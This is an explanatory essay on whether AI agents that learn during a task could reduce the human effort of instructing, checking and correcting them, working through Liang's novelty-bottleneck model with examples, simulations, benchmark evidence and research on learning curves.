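# Learning during the task: could AI agents that learn as they work need less instruction from people?

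## How an AI agent works and what a person has to tell it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. People give agents programming, bookkeeping and office work, and have to explain what they want wherever the agent cannot work it out. A new employee needs similar instruction in the first week, but usually needs less each week after that, having learned where things are and how the employer likes them done. It is an open question whether an agent could likewise need less instruction as a task goes on. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that the human effort behind a task grows in proportion to its size, and identifies learning during the task as the most likely way to avoid this.

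Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to rebuild the firm's invoicing system, and the job involves 1,000 decisions, from the names of database columns to the wording of a payment reminder. The agent can settle 700 of them from its training, because most invoicing systems handle them the same way. It cannot infer the other 300. The figures are only illustrative, since real jobs do not divide neatly into countable decisions, but they make it easier to say what learning would have to achieve.

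### The loop, the context and the weights

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions and working directory, any standing instructions from the user, and finally the user's request. The software converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model produces more tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle stops when the model produces a message instead of another tool call. This message may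 report finished work or ask the user a question, and hundreds of tool calls may come before it.

In the invoicing job, the agent might list the tables of the old database, open the invoice table, and write a script that copies ten invoices into the new system. When it runs the script, it might get an error message about a missing tax field. That message is now part of the prompt, so the agent can take it into account in its next attempt.

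The model's context is everything it receives at a given step. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the context includes the user's instructions, the files the agent has opened, the model's own earlier replies and some material that never appears on the user's screen. The harness is the software around the model that builds the context, runs the tool calls and keeps any notes.

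Codex makes every request self-contained, so it sends the whole history each time. If the owner writes partway through the work that credit notes need their own number series, that sentence joins the history and the model receives it again at each later step. But every model has a context window, a limit on the total tokens of input and output it can handle in one request. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, a step Bolin calls compaction. The remark about credit notes may not survive compaction in a usable form.

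A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit of its neural network influences another. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article in the AI publication Transformer, developers freeze the weights of their leading models at release, so praising an answer in a chat does not change them. The model seems to remember things because the software keeps text in a separate database and puts it back into the context when needed.

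A model in ordinary use therefore carries nothing from one session to the next unless a person or the harness stores it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a manual page for Claude Code, describes two stores: a file of instructions that the user writes, and notes that the agent writes from the user's corrections and preferences. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes at the start of every session. Anthropic advises users to add to the instruction file when they repeat a correction from the last session, or when a new teammate would need the same information. Codex has a similar feature, which users must switch on. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it carries stable preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls into later work.

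A store of this kind holds only what a person or a program chose to save, whereas an employee remembers a good deal without anyone choosing what to keep. The first memory feature in ChatGPT, from April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user explicitly asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that anything not saved in the feature's notes was lost, and describes a later system that compiles memories from past chats in the background.

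The agent's finished work persists too. If the owner explains the rule for late payers in a chat on Friday and opens a new session on Monday, the chat is gone from the context, but the code the agent wrote on Friday is still on the disk. The agent can open that code and see that a reminder goes out after 21 days. It will not find the owner's reason for choosing 21 days unless someone wrote it down, and knowing the reason would help the agent make similar decisions later.

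### How a model's behaviour can change

In-context learning happens when material in a model's context changes its behaviour without changing its weights. OpenAI first demonstrated it in language models with GPT-3 in 2020, according to Transformer. For example, the agent gives credit notes their own numbers after the owner's remark, but would stop doing so if the remark were removed from its context.

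Training changes a model's weights. In fine-tuning, developers continue training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the output they want, which makes the model more likely to produce similar outputs. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. A test, a program or a human judge scores each of the model's attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities because new training overwrites the weights they depended on.

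A low-rank adapter is a cheaper way to fine-tune. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. Instead of changing such a matrix W, the developer leaves it alone and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + B × A

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one, and their product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or about 0.4 per cent as many. According to Transformer, an adapter for a whole model takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. Adapters suit small adjustments better than large changes of skill.

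### Continual learning, within one task and across several

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience during use, without the loss of earlier abilities. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, who built a set of 600 professional assignments to measure such improvement in agents, write it as an update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for whatever the agent retains outside them, such as notes and saved procedures. The experience e consists of records of the agent's actions and their results, including any feedback, and n counts the updates. U is the procedure that uses e to update θ, s, or both. When the weights are fixed, as they were in all of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, only s changes. For example, an agent that writes down that credit notes have their own number series changes only s. Test-time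 training, which updates weights on the material a model meets in use, changes θ if the weights it updates are the model's own.

On this definition, an agent with a notebook counts as a learner if its notes improve its later work. Liang grants that current agents update their context during a task, but points out that they don't update their weights or their ability to generalise, so his model treats the agent's starting knowledge as fixed until the task ends. This disagreement is partly about what to call learning. The owner of the firm cares whether an answer given at decision 40 saves the agent from asking a question at decision 700, and it matters little where the agent stored the answer. Storage would matter if notes and weights differed in how widely a lesson applies. For example, a written rule about late payers might help with the next late payer but not with a customer who disputes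 a bill. Experiments would have to show whether notes and weights differ in this way.

Within-task learning uses the early steps of a task to improve later steps of the same task, as when what an agent learns from decision 40 helps it with decision 700. Across-task learning uses finished tasks to improve later ones. For example, an agent that has rebuilt one invoicing system might rebuild the next with fewer questions. According to Liang, experience from past tasks lets an agent begin the next one with fewer unknowns, but only within-task learning could stop human effort from growing in proportion to the task's length.

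Where one task ends and another begins is partly a matter of convention. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, a "task" is a series of five different assignments in the same job, and the agent must pass each assignment before the next one opens. The agent also keeps its notes from one series to the next. Under the benchmark's definition, a lesson that carries over from the second assignment to the fourth is within-task learning, though an office worker would probably call these separate tasks. The invoicing project is ambiguous in the same way, since the owner could hand it over whole or as twenty small tasks.

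### Four kinds of human effort

Liang divides what the person contributes into four parts and adds them up:

human effort = specification + verification + correction + decomposition

Specification is telling the agent what result is wanted, at the start or along the way, as when the owner writes that reminders go out after 21 days. Verification is checking the work, for instance by comparing forty invoices from the new system with the same forty from the old one. Correction is getting errors fixed, such as the wrong tax that the owner finds on three of those invoices. Decomposition is dividing the job into pieces that an agent can manage, such as the import of old records first, then the invoice layout, then the reminders.

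A task's specification burden is the total effort a person spends on specification over the whole task. A better-informed agent would reduce this part of a person's work most directly, but the other parts may not shrink with it. An owner who no longer has to explain anything may still want to look at the invoices before customers do. Checking also can't replace specifying because, as Liang observes, being able to judge whether an output is correct doesn't mean you know what the correct output is.

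A single sentence from the owner can belong to two of these categories. "Don't send that reminder to the hospital" corrects an error and also gives the agent new information about what the owner wants. Correcting a wrong tax sum only fixes the error, because the agent already knew that the owner wanted correct sums.

### Learning the environment and learning what the owner wants

The 300 decisions that the agent cannot infer are open for different reasons. Some depend on facts about the firm's files and systems, and others on what the owner wants. A few examples:

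| What the agent does not know | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the old database store prices with tax or without? | Query the database and compare the totals with invoices already sent |
| Which layout does the bank use for its payment files? | Open last month's file |
| Are two customer records the same company? | Compare addresses and tax numbers |
| How should the firm treat customers who pay late? | The owner |
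| May an old customer keep a discount that no longer fits the price list? | The owner |

The agent can discover the facts about its environment on its own. It can use its tools to run a trial import, and if it guesses wrong about tax, a total won't match. An owner who remembers how the database stores tax can save the agent some time by saying so, but the agent can manage without that help. It can't use a query to find out how patient the owner wants to be with a customer who is six weeks late. It has to learn that from the owner, through an instruction, an answer to a question or a reaction to a draft.

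The division between what an agent can find out for itself and what a person has to tell it appears in existing products and tests. Claude Code has a command that examines a project and drafts an instruction file with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. Anthropic recommends that the user then add what the agent would not discover by itself. Zhao and colleagues, who classify the knowledge that carries over between assignments, put the user's preferences in a separate category from the use of tools and from data that earlier work produced.

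The two sorts of fact sometimes overlap. For example, the old records may show that the firm has never charged interest on a late payment. The agent can find this fact about the environment without help. It is also evidence about what the owner wants, but the evidence is ambiguous. The owner may have a policy of leniency, or may never have got round to charging interest and want the new system to do it. The records can narrow the question, but the owner still has to answer it.

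Liang counts a decision as novel when the agent cannot reliably predict what the person intends, and calls the share of such decisions the novelty fraction. In the invoicing job it is 300 in 1,000, or 0.3. The definition fits awkwardly when a decision depends on how a twelve-year-old database stores tax, because the owner has no intention about that. The agent can predict well enough that the owner wants the tax to be right, but not which calculation will make it right. Once the agent has investigated, decisions of this sort can drop out of the 300 without any word from the owner. A falling number of questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything about the person it works for. An agent that asks ten questions on Monday and two on Thursday may only have finished exploring the database.

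On Monday, the owner does not yet know some of their own wishes. The owner might say in advance that every late payer should get the same reminder, then object on seeing the draft addressed to a customer of thirty years. Liang uses the term "latent preferences" for wishes that surface only in this way. The agent could not have learned of this one by asking directly, because the owner did not yet know the answer.

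## The argument that human effort grows in step with the task

Liang treats every task as a sequence of E decisions, of which a share ν are novel. In the invoicing job, E is 1,000 and ν is 0.3. A better agent reduces the effort a person spends on each decision, but in Liang's model a job twice as long still takes twice the total effort, H.

### Where the effort comes from

Each decision carries some intent, meaning information about the outcome the person wants. Liang writes I(T) for the total intent of a task T, and M for the part that the agent can infer from what it already knows. The person has to supply the rest:

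H_spec = I(T) − M ≈ ν × E

The approximation counts one unit of effort per novel decision. The firm's owner would supply 300 units for the invoicing job, and 600 for a job of 2,000 decisions with the same ν.

Verification takes human effort of at least c_v × E, where the constant c_v depends on how far the person trusts the agent. An owner who inspects one invoice in twenty has twice as many to inspect when the number of invoices doubles. More trust lowers c_v, but Liang argues that finding out how far to trust an agent also takes experience in proportion to E.

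Liang models the need for correction by treating the agent's work as a path that drifts from the intended one. Each step adds a random error of typical size σ. Some errors cancel others, so the expected drift after E steps grows with the square root of E. To keep the drift within a tolerance δ, a person has to correct the agent about every δ²/σ² steps. If σ is 0.1 and δ is 1, the person makes a correction every 100 steps, or ten times in the invoicing job and twenty times in a job twice as long.

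Liang gives no separate argument for decomposition and simply assigns it a constant cost per decision. The total is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_c and c_d are the constants for correction and decomposition. Liang calls this step "essentially bookkeeping", and acknowledges that the model assumes linear growth from the start: every decision has a fixed cost, and a fixed share of decisions needs the person.

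Liang does claim to derive one further result, that effort either grows in proportion to E or, if all four constants are zero, does not grow at all. It never grows with, say, the square root of E, which would mean that a job four times as long took only twice the effort. Liang describes this as the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. But it is hardly more of a discovery than the sum, because a fixed number multiplied by E can only be zero or proportional to E. An intermediate case would need one of the constants to shrink as the task gets longer, whereas the model assumes they stay fixed.

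### The comparison with Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much a program can gain from running on many processors. If a share p of the work can be spread over N processors, and the rest has to run in sequence, the program runs faster by a factor of

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, this factor approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − p). Liang's version replaces processors with agents and 1 − p with ν. At ν = 0.3, even an unlimited number of agents could finish the work only 3.3 times as fast. At ν = 0.1, the limit is ten times. Liang uses the second case to interpret a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If about a tenth of scientific work consists of insights that each depend on the one before, agents could speed it up at most about tenfold.

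Amdahl's law, however, applies to a job of fixed size and does not determine what happens to the sequential share when the job grows. Suppose the owner's 300 answers cover everything the firm wants from its invoices, and the owner then adds a subsidiary that follows the same policies. The job now has 2,000 decisions but still needs only 300 answers from the owner, so the human share falls from 30 to 15 per cent and the limit rises from 3.3 to 6.7. Amdahl's formula is correct in both cases, but it does not require ν to stay the same as E grows, as it must for effort to keep pace with the task.

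Liang also considers teams. Several people can share the work of specification and finish sooner, but they have to coordinate, and the total effort in the model remains proportional to E.

### What happens if an assumption fails

The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang discusses the failure of each.

One assumption is that decisions are independent, so that settling one does not settle others. But people often give instructions as rules, and a rule such as "nobody gets a reminder in the first 21 days" can settle dozens of decisions about schedules, templates and exceptions. Liang grants this but claims that rules reduce specification by a constant factor, which would leave it proportional to E. Liang also claims that specification still grows at least as fast as E to the power 1 − ε, where ε is an unspecified positive number. This second claim allows slower growth than the model's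 central claim. A job ten times as large could take as little as 7.9 times the specification if ε were 0.1, or 3.2 times if ε were 0.5. Liang neither derives this power nor estimates ε, so how much specification a person could save by giving rules remains open.

Novelty is also all-or-nothing in the model, so the agent either knows what the person wants or has to be told. A real agent might guess the right tone for a reminder 70 per cent of the time. Liang argues that such partial knowledge reduces human effort without changing how that effort grows with the task, because any fixed chance of needing the person adds up over a long enough task. This is correct unless that chance keeps falling as the agent works.

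The model further assumes that checking requires inspection. Automated tests or formal proofs could replace much of it, and Liang adds a variable v, from 0 to 1, for how far a machine can judge the output. One of the paper's calculations puts effort per decision at

H/E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

At ν = 0.3, this comes to 0.37 when no automatic check exists and 0.08 when automatic checks cover everything. Most of the reduction comes from the term that contains ν, although Liang writes elsewhere that verifiability reduces the effort of checking and correction but does not change ν. A test could reduce what the owner has to specify only if it contained information about what the owner wants, and someone has to put that information there. For example, a test that fails whenever a reminder goes out before day 21 contains the owner's decision about the 21 days. Writing the test is a form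 of specification, though perhaps an efficient one, since the agent can run it thousands of times.

Liang's fourth assumption is that the person knows at the outset what they want. If they discover some of their wishes only by seeing results, they have to stay involved for the whole task, which Liang thinks strengthens the case that human effort grows linearly. The model excludes agents that pursue their own goals, which would need no specification.

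Finally, the argument assumes that the agent learns nothing during the task. If the agent did learn, and ν fell in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far, specification would grow only with the logarithm of E. Liang says that no current system shows this decline, and that achieving it would take a new kind of architecture rather than larger versions of current models.

### The simulation

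Liang's simulation goes through a task one decision at a time and does not model decomposition. For each decision, the program draws a random number to determine whether the decision is novel. If it is, the person spends 1 unit of effort specifying it. The program then draws another number to determine whether the agent gets the decision right. If the agent gets it wrong, it catches its own error with probability r. Each error it misses takes the person 2 units to correct, and every decision takes a small amount of effort to check, whether or not anything went wrong.

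Liang ran 50 trials at each of nine task sizes, from 10 to 5,000 decisions, and fitted the results to H ∝ E^α, where H is human effort and E is task size. An α of 1 means that effort is proportional to task size.

| Setting | ν | Agent right on routine / novel decisions | r | Checking cost | α | Effort per decision at E = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 0.1 | 95% / 30% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.377 |
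| Medium novelty | 0.3 | 95% / 30% | 0 | 0.05 | 1.004 | 0.841 |
| High novelty | 0.8 | 95% / 30% | 0 | 0.05 | 1.002 | 1.990 |
| High capability | 0.3 | 99% / 70% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.004 | 0.360 |

These results illustrate the assumptions but do not test them, because a few lines of arithmetic predict them without running the program. At ν = 0.3, specification takes an average effort of 0.30 per decision and checking takes 0.05. The agent gets 70 per cent of the novel decisions and 5 per cent of the routine ones wrong, which makes 0.245 errors per decision and adds 0.49 in correction effort. The total is 0.84, close to the simulated 0.841. Because none of these averages depends on E, the exponent had to be 1, apart from random noise. Liang agrees that the simulations do not prove the model, and describes them as a check that the consequences follow from the assumptions.

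The results also depend heavily on the chosen settings. In the first three rows, the agent still gets 70 per cent of novel decisions wrong after the person has specified them. In the worst case, at ν = 0.8, correction accounts for more than half the effort (1.14 of 1.99 units). The high-capability agent has the same ν as the medium one but causes only 0.04 units of correction, and specification accounts for 0.30 of its 0.36 units. If agents become this reliable without learning what the person wants, specification will make up most of the remaining effort.

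In a separate run, Liang varied the probability that the agent infers the person's intent correctly. Effort per decision fell from 1.050 when the agent inferred nothing to 0.151 at 90 per cent and 0.060 at 99 per cent. Liang stresses that effort still grows linearly with the task in every case. But over a thousand decisions, the owner of the firm would surely care about the difference between 1,050 units of effort and 60.

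### How often a person has to check

Liang gives a second reason for linear growth, which comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes E steps without an error with probability p^E. At 99 per cent per step, that is only 36.6 per cent for a hundred steps. To keep the chance of a faultless stretch at or above a target R, the person has to check the work every k steps, where k is the largest whole number no greater than

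log R / log p

Liang concludes that the frequency of checks falls "only logarithmically" as agents improve. The formula gives a different result. With Liang's own target of 80 per cent:

| Reliability per step | Chance of 100 faultless steps | Steps between checks | Checks in a job of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 4 | 250 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 22 | about 45 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 223 | 4 |
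| 99.99% | 99.0% | 2,231 | none |

For reliable agents, the interval k between checks is close to 0.22 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth also cuts the number of checks to about a tenth. Karpathy observes that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes roughly the same engineering effort. If he is right, the number of checks falls exponentially as engineering effort increases. The drift model behaves similarly. Its interval is δ²/σ², so halving the typical error σ makes the interval four times as long.

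Liang is right that the number of checks stays proportional to E if p is fixed. But at 99.9 per cent reliability, the owner would check the invoicing job four times rather than forty-five, and at 99.99 per cent would not need to check it until the end. Higher reliability could therefore mean that checking takes little of the owner's time on any job of ordinary length. It would not give the agent the owner's answers to the 300 open decisions, so the argument about checking supports a bottleneck less than the argument about specification does.

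### The evidence from software development

Liang cites several studies as consistent with the model. The most rigorous is a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

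Liang's explanation is that novelty (ν) was high, so instructing and checking the AI took more effort than it saved. Some of what the developers reported fits this. They said the AI lacked undocumented knowledge of the project, and one described how hard it was to convey why a particular line of code had to stay. But Becker and colleagues found evidence for four other causes, including the size of the projects and the AI's low reliability (developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions). Nobody measured ν in the trial, so high novelty is one possible explanation among several.

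The trial cannot show how effort grows with the size of a task either. Becker and colleagues asked for tasks of no more than two hours and had the developers split anything longer. Their main analysis estimates a single percentage effect for tasks of all lengths. If larger jobs take more effort to split, the recorded times probably don't include that effort.

METR's follow-up points towards a speed-up. It began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) reports that AI shortened the work by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for that reason. Liang takes this reluctance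 as a sign that the value of AI is real but depends on ν. METR attributes the reluctance mainly to higher expectations of AI, and partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Liang's model could fit either a slowdown or a speed-up, because its constants can take any value.

The other workplace figures concern whole organisations. Liang cites a 2024 finding from DORA, a Google research programme that surveyed about 39,000 professionals, that each 25 per cent increase in AI adoption went with 1.5 per cent less software delivered and 7.2 per cent less stability. Liang connects this with errors compounding over many steps, but these are correlations across firms, and a fall in stability could have many causes. The figures also do not measure how much effort people spent on tasks of different sizes.

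Liang's remaining evidence on software is a comparison of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix single issues from public software projects, and Liang puts their success rate at 65 to 75 per cent. In SWE-EVO, agents must make all the changes between one release of a program and the next, and Liang puts their success rate at 19 to 21 per cent. Liang attributes the difference to novelty.

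*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) builds the harder benchmark from 48 releases of seven Python projects. On average, a task involves changes to 21 files and has a specification of about 2,400 words. In the current version of the paper's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solves 72.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and 22.9 per cent of SWE-EVO. Combining several issues in one task could cause such a drop even if none was more novel than the rest. An agent that solves single issues 72.8 per cent of the time would solve five independent ones in a row only 20 per cent of the time. SWE-EVO tasks do combine many changes, and those that no agent solved had an average of 14.8 linked pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), compared with 1.7 for the easiest group.

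The agent's harness also matters a lot. Le and colleagues report 25 per cent as the best result, but their table shows the Chinese model GLM-4.7 at 39.6 per cent with one harness and 4.2 per cent with another, even though the wishes behind the release notes were the same. Some of their evidence favours Liang, as they attribute more than 60 per cent of GPT-5's failures to difficulty in following the instructions. But another language model assigned those labels, and no one has yet compared them with human judgements. Removing the extra text of linked discussions from the specification lowered scores only modestly. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites the same gap between the benchmarks and interprets it as a weakness in sustained planning and in keeping earlier functions intact.

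SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its credibility. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the solutions or problem texts from memory. Flawed tests lower scores while memorised solutions raise them, so the true gap between scores on this benchmark and on SWE-EVO is uncertain. OpenAI recommended a successor with longer tasks, SWE-bench Pro. It reports that leading models' scores on the public portion of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and it has since audited that benchmark for flaws as well.

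Even a flawless benchmark of this kind would not test Liang's main claim. In SWE-EVO, the agent gets the whole specification at the start, and nobody answers its questions or corrects its work along the way. The scores measure how often agents succeed and don't include human effort. A direct test would have people assign jobs of several sizes to the same agent, hold the required quality constant, and record the minutes they spend on instructions, checks and corrections. None of the studies Liang cites did this.

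Liang also does not measure ν for any real job; the values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 are simulation settings. Liang cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that firms could profitably automate 4.6 per cent of tasks, but that figure depends on what automation costs, and a task can be too expensive to automate even if the agent needs no further instruction about what people want. Records of how people spend their time would not be enough to determine ν either, because the owner might spend ten hours a week answering questions about invoices when two pages of written policy would do.

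Claude Opus 4.6 helped with the mathematics in Liang's paper, wrote the simulation code and drafted much of the text. Liang reports that the human effort grew in proportion to the paper's complexity, and presents this as a data point consistent with the thesis. This is an impression from a single project, with no record of the hours.

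## How much specification falls if novelty declines during a task

Liang's linear result depends on a novelty fraction that stays the same from the first decision to the last. Suppose instead that it changes as the agent works, and write ν(t) for the chance that the agent needs the person for decision number t. With one unit of effort per novel decision, the expected specification for a task of E decisions is a sum:

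H_spec = ν(1) + ν(2) + … + ν(E)

If ν(t) stays at 0.3, the sum is 0.3 × E, as in the original model. If ν(t) falls, the sum depends on when the decline starts, how fast it is and whether it stops.

### Adding up a declining share

One simple description of a decline is ν(t) = ν₀ × t^(−α), where ν₀ is the novelty of the first decision and α sets the pace. For α between 0 and 1 and a large E, the sum is close to

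ν₀ × E^(1−α) / (1 − α)

At α = 1 the sum grows with the logarithm of E, and above 1 it never passes a fixed ceiling. With ν₀ = 0.3, as in the invoicing job, the expected number of answers from the owner is:

| α | Growth with task size | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.3 | E^0.7 | 54 | 270 |
| 0.5 | square root of E | 19 | 60 |
| 1 | log E | 2.2 | 2.9 |
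| 2 | bounded | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The row for α = 1 gives Liang's logarithmic result. The rows for 0.3 and 0.5 show intermediate rates of growth, which Liang's main proposition excludes by assuming that the agent learns nothing during the task. Liang also says that any α above 0 within a single task would falsify the framework. That includes 0.3 and 0.5, although Liang never works out the totals for intermediate rates.

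Even a modest α greatly reduces specification. With α at 0.3, the chance that the agent needs the owner is still about 4 per cent at decision 1,000, but by then the owner has given 54 answers instead of 300. A higher α does not reduce checking. At Liang's rate of 0.05 units per decision, checking a job of 10,000 decisions takes 500 units, more than specification takes in any row except the top one.

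The totals for α = 1 look too good to be true, and the start of the curve explains why. Novelty falls from 0.3 to 0.03 by the tenth decision, so the owner answers about one question in the first ten decisions and one or two in the remaining 990. No employee picks up a firm's policies that quickly. A more believable curve starts slowly:

ν(t) = 0.3 / (1 + t/100)

Here novelty takes 100 decisions to halve, and by decision 1,000 it has fallen to 0.027. The owner gives about 72 answers in a job of 1,000 decisions and 138 in a job of 10,000. Growth is still logarithmic, since each further tenfold increase in the job adds about 69 answers. But the total at 1,000 decisions is higher than for α = 0.3, even though answers eventually grow faster in that case. The total stays higher than for α = 0.3 until roughly 2,200 decisions, and higher than for α = 0.5 until nearly 130,000. For a job of ordinary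 size, how soon an agent begins learning can matter more than how slowly the number of answers eventually grows.

Novelty might also stop falling before it reaches zero. Suppose 2 per cent of decisions stay open however much the agent learns, on top of a decline with α = 0.5. The owner then gives about 39 answers in 1,000 decisions and 260 in 10,000. The number of answers eventually grows linearly again, but at 0.02 per decision instead of 0.3.

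Liang makes a related point with a formula in which total effort on routine decisions grows only logarithmically with their number. Liang reports that effort per decision falls to zero without novelty, but that even 1 per cent novelty prevents this. However, the formula also includes 0.05 units of checking per decision, so effort per decision levels off at 0.05 without novelty and 0.06 with 1 per cent novelty. It would fall to zero without novelty only if the checking were left out.

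### How fast people improve with practice

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a power law of practice, in which the time a person takes to do a task falls as a power of the number of repetitions, the same form as t^(−α). Economists use this form for organisations, relating the labour hours needed to make one unit to the number of units made so far. If hours fall by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, α is about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

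If novelty fell at that pace from 0.3, the invoicing job would need about 48 answers and a job ten times the size about 228. When novelty falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of a job's length, a job twice as long needs about 1.6 times the specification (2 × 0.8). It would need about 1.4 times as much if novelty fell by 30 per cent, and twice as much if novelty didn't fall.

Psychologists have since disputed the power law. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported in 2000 that individuals improve exponentially, that is, by the same percentage with every repetition. According to *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), the power law was an artefact of averaging over people who each follow an exponential curve. If novelty also declined exponentially, say as 0.3 × e^(−t/100), the owner would never give more than about 30 answers, however long the job. But response times can't fall to zero, so their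 curves level off above it. If novelty also levelled off above zero, the number of answers would eventually grow linearly with the length of the job.

The two camps may both be right. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites a simulation study in which averages of exponential curves became power functions. Psychologists regard this averaging as a source of error when they want to know how one person learns, but the firm's owner cares about the total effort of teaching the agent many subjects. The agent might learn the payment terms quickly and the etiquette of discounts slowly, with exponential progress on each. If the rates of learning across subjects follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 per cent per decision, the combined curve is exactly the slow starter, 0.3 / (1 + t/100). The owner soon stops hearing about payment terms, but the subjects the agent learns slowly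 keep adding to the total.

A slow start also fits the evidence on human practice. *Refining the Law of Practice* finds support for a delayed exponential law in a clear majority of the experimental set-ups it covers. Under this law, improvement reaches its full rate only after a delay. If novelty stayed at 0.3 for a delay of 100 decisions, the owner would have to give 30 more answers, as many as during all the later exponential learning.

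In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed data from a large car maker's assembly plant to follow what happened to knowledge gained in production. The workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. The economists consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. A lesson can apparently survive after workers forget it, if somebody builds it into the way the work is done. This is encouraging for agents that learn through notes and procedures while their weights stay fixed.

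Organisations forget too. *Learning and Forgetting*, an economic study of aircraft production, found that a model in which past experience loses value over time fitted the data much better than the simple idea that a firm's unit cost must fall as its cumulative output grows.

Forgetting sharply increases the amount of specification an agent needs. Suppose the agent follows the curve for α = 0.5, but loses 1 per cent of its accumulated experience with each new decision. Its experience then never exceeds the equivalent of 100 decisions, and novelty settles at 0.03. The owner gives about 34 answers in 1,000 decisions, compared with 19 if the agent forgot nothing. In 10,000 decisions the figures are about 304 and 60. With steady forgetting, the number of answers ends up growing in proportion to the number of decisions, even though the job hasn't changed. An agent whose software keeps shortening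 its history could forget in this way unless it saves the owner's answers outside that history.

All these studies measure seconds, hours or costs, which are only proxies for novelty. Workers get faster with practice even at a job they understood perfectly on the first day, and unit costs can fall because the firm bought a better machine. Conversely, a new bookkeeper may work as slowly in March as in January but no longer ask how to treat late payers. A closer measure would be a monthly count of the questions a new employee asks per hundred decisions and the corrections the manager makes unprompted. Even this count would leave out what the manager learns. By March, the manager may need only one sentence to explain what took five minutes in January.

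### Whether new things keep turning up

An agent could remember every answer and still need more of them if the task kept producing new kinds of decision. The nearest measurements come from research on how often people meet something for the first time. In a long text, the number of different words keeps growing, but more slowly than the text itself. This regularity is called Heaps' law:

D(N) ∝ N^β

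N is the length of the sequence, D the number of different items in it, and β is less than 1. The rate at which new items appear falls as t^(β−1), so α in the earlier formulas corresponds to 1 − β. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, measured β in four collections of data on human activity, one of them in two ways. The last two columns follow from their figures by arithmetic:

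| What counts as new | β | α = 1 − β | New items in a sequence ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word in the texts of Project Gutenberg | 0.45 | 0.55 | 2.8 times as many |
| An artist on Last.fm, a music service | 0.56 | 0.44 | 3.6 times |
| A song on Last.fm | 0.68 | 0.32 | 4.8 times |
| A page that a Wikipedia contributor has not edited before | 0.77 | 0.23 | 5.9 times |
| A tag on del.icio.us, a bookmarking site | 0.78 | 0.22 | 6.0 times |

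In all five measurements, novelty declined but did not reach zero. If novelty in office work decisions declined in the same way, and a fixed share of the new decisions needed the owner's input, specification would grow at one of the intermediate rates that Liang's main proposition excludes.

The Yule–Simon model, an older model of word use, makes the same assumption as Liang. In it, each word in a text is new with a constant probability and otherwise repeats an earlier word, so the vocabulary grows in proportion to the text. Tria and colleagues object that this model can't produce both slower vocabulary growth and realistic word frequencies. In their model, the rate of novelty depends on what has already happened.

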